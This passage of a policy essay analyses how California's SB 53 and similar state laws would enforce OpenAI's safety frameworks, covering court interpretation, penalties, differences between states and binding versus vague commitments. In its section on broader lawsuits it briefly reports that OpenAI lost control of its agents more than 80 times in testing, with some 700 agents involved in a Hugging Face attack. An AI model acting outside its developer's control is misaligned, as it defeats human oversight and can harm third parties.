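A judge would first have to decide which document was legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under SB 53, but it is undated, so it does not show whether the Preparedness Framework had that status in February. The judge would then have to interpret the disputed row. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the company that wrote it, but they also tend to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt when a law imposes a penalty. It is hard to predict which principle a California judge would apply to a safety framework, which is a public promise that a statute makes enforceable.

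A court's answer would be more useful once it arrived. The judge would give public reasons, and a California appeals court's decision would bind the state's trial courts in later cases. But companies and officials often settle, and a settlement would leave the meaning of the wording as uncertain as before. A panel is clearly better for resolving a dispute like this one before a release. Its published ruling could also guide other developers, though it would carry less weight than an appeals court's decision.

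### Broad laws behind the specific ones

Complying with SB 53 would not make a developer safe from lawsuits. California Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face break-in has two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older and broader than SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow "its own internal policies".

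California's unfair competition and public nuisance claims against OpenAI both depend on open-ended standards. Unfair competition covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. For the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on either claim. A developer's lawyers could only guess roughly where a judge would draw the line, and the developer could not have asked a judge beforehand.

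The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be about $3.5 million. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

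An OpenAI spokesperson also said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Any prosecutor with limited staff has to choose cases, and Bonta may have had good reasons to start with OpenAI, since the attack was unusually large and he accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. But an SRO that examined every member on the same schedule would give a developer less reason to think that publicity had decided who got punished.

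### One framework under several laws

Developers can manage differences between state laws when these concern quantities such as reporting deadlines, because they can follow the shortest deadline everywhere. Doing so leaves a developer less time to investigate, so it may report events that turn out not to qualify.

Differences in interpretation are harder to manage. The three states' laws use much the same words, but a California court's reading does not bind courts in New York or Illinois, so courts in the three states could interpret the disputed row of OpenAI's table differently. OpenAI would then have to follow the strictest reading everywhere or run its internal safeguards differently in each state, which makes little sense for a model that employees share.

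The laws also affect one another because a developer will probably want to publish one framework for all three states. If New York's new office demands more detail, the added promises become enforceable in California and Illinois too. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already serves two legal systems, since OpenAI also uses it as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. Breaking a commitment written to satisfy the European Commission can therefore lead directly to a fine in California, even though in the EU it would only be evidence of a violation.

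Developers could publish a separate framework for each jurisdiction, but this would make it harder for the public to know what a company had promised. The states could deal with much of the problem by agreeing on a common form and publishing joint guidance on the terms their laws share. A federal law could do the same. Uncertainty over whether Congress will override the state laws makes it harder to plan for 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

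### Whether the rule will last

The first AI statutes have been less stable, and so harder to plan around, than expected given how difficult it is to change a statute's text. New York rewrote its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it, before it had taken effect.

A more basic problem with SB 53 is that the duties it enforces change every time a developer rewrites its framework, even though the statute's text can stay the same for years. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes further new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

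These changes make OpenAI's rules stricter, and a company that learns from an incident should change its rules. But the developer knows about changes before its customers and competitors do, and can time them to suit its releases. Compliance under SB 53 is therefore quite predictable for the developer, if it writes its rules clearly, and much less predictable for everyone else.

The Takeover Panel also changes its rules fairly often, but one committee normally consults the public first, and each new rule then applies to every bidder from the same date. An AI panel could do the same, and could let a developer close to release finish under the old rule unless the change dealt with a serious danger.

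### Why vague promises are safer

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as very low because developers need only adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and not break it. He meant this as a criticism of OpenAI, but it also implies that a developer's lawyers can avoid the next dispute by making the plan less specific.

OpenAI's two frameworks show how this could happen. The Preparedness Framework contains the specific requirement at issue in February. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", the company promises to tailor safety measures "as appropriate" so that risks stay at acceptable levels. It leaves practices that go beyond the law to the Preparedness Framework. A breach of the vaguer promise would be much harder to prove.

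OpenAI says it has two documents because the laws have their own definitions and computing thresholds. That explanation is reasonable, so the separation is weak evidence of an attempt to avoid liability. But if OpenAI broke one of its more precise promises, the Attorney General might have to use a broader and less certain law than SB 53 and argue that OpenAI had deceived the public, as he does in the Hugging Face case.

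The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to set the minimum content of a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a Commerce Department official. A useful minimum would require a framework to state which test results trigger each safeguard, whether the safeguard applies to internal use, and who decides when the tests are inconclusive. Such a framework would probably have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. There is a real risk, usually raised as an objection, that companies will treat the minimum as all they need to do, but SB 53 already allows them to promise very little.

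Outside approval would go further by letting a panel or an agency reject a framework that was too vague to enforce. Developers could also need approval for any change that weakened their framework. They should be able to strengthen it immediately, since making them wait would discourage improvements. Developers and reviewers would sometimes disagree about whether a change weakened the framework. OpenAI called its new reading in February a clarification, while the Midas Project would presumably have called it a weakening. Approval would also require expert staff, and it could help a developer defend an inadequate framework in court.

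Since 2015, the UK's Takeover Code has distinguished a bidder's binding undertakings about what it will do after a takeover from its statements of intention. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer ARM in 2016, it gave undertakings to keep ARM's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British workforce within five years. A bidder can state only an intention, but everyone can see that it has done so. AI developers could label their promises in the same way, with binding status compulsory for the minimum content. They could then keep making ambitious promises and describe experimental safeguards without risking a fine every time an experiment failed.

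A legislature could also direct courts to read ambiguous commitments against the developer unless the developer had asked for a ruling before acting. This would give companies a good reason to write clearly and ask early, but without a compulsory minimum it would also give them another reason to remove such commitments.
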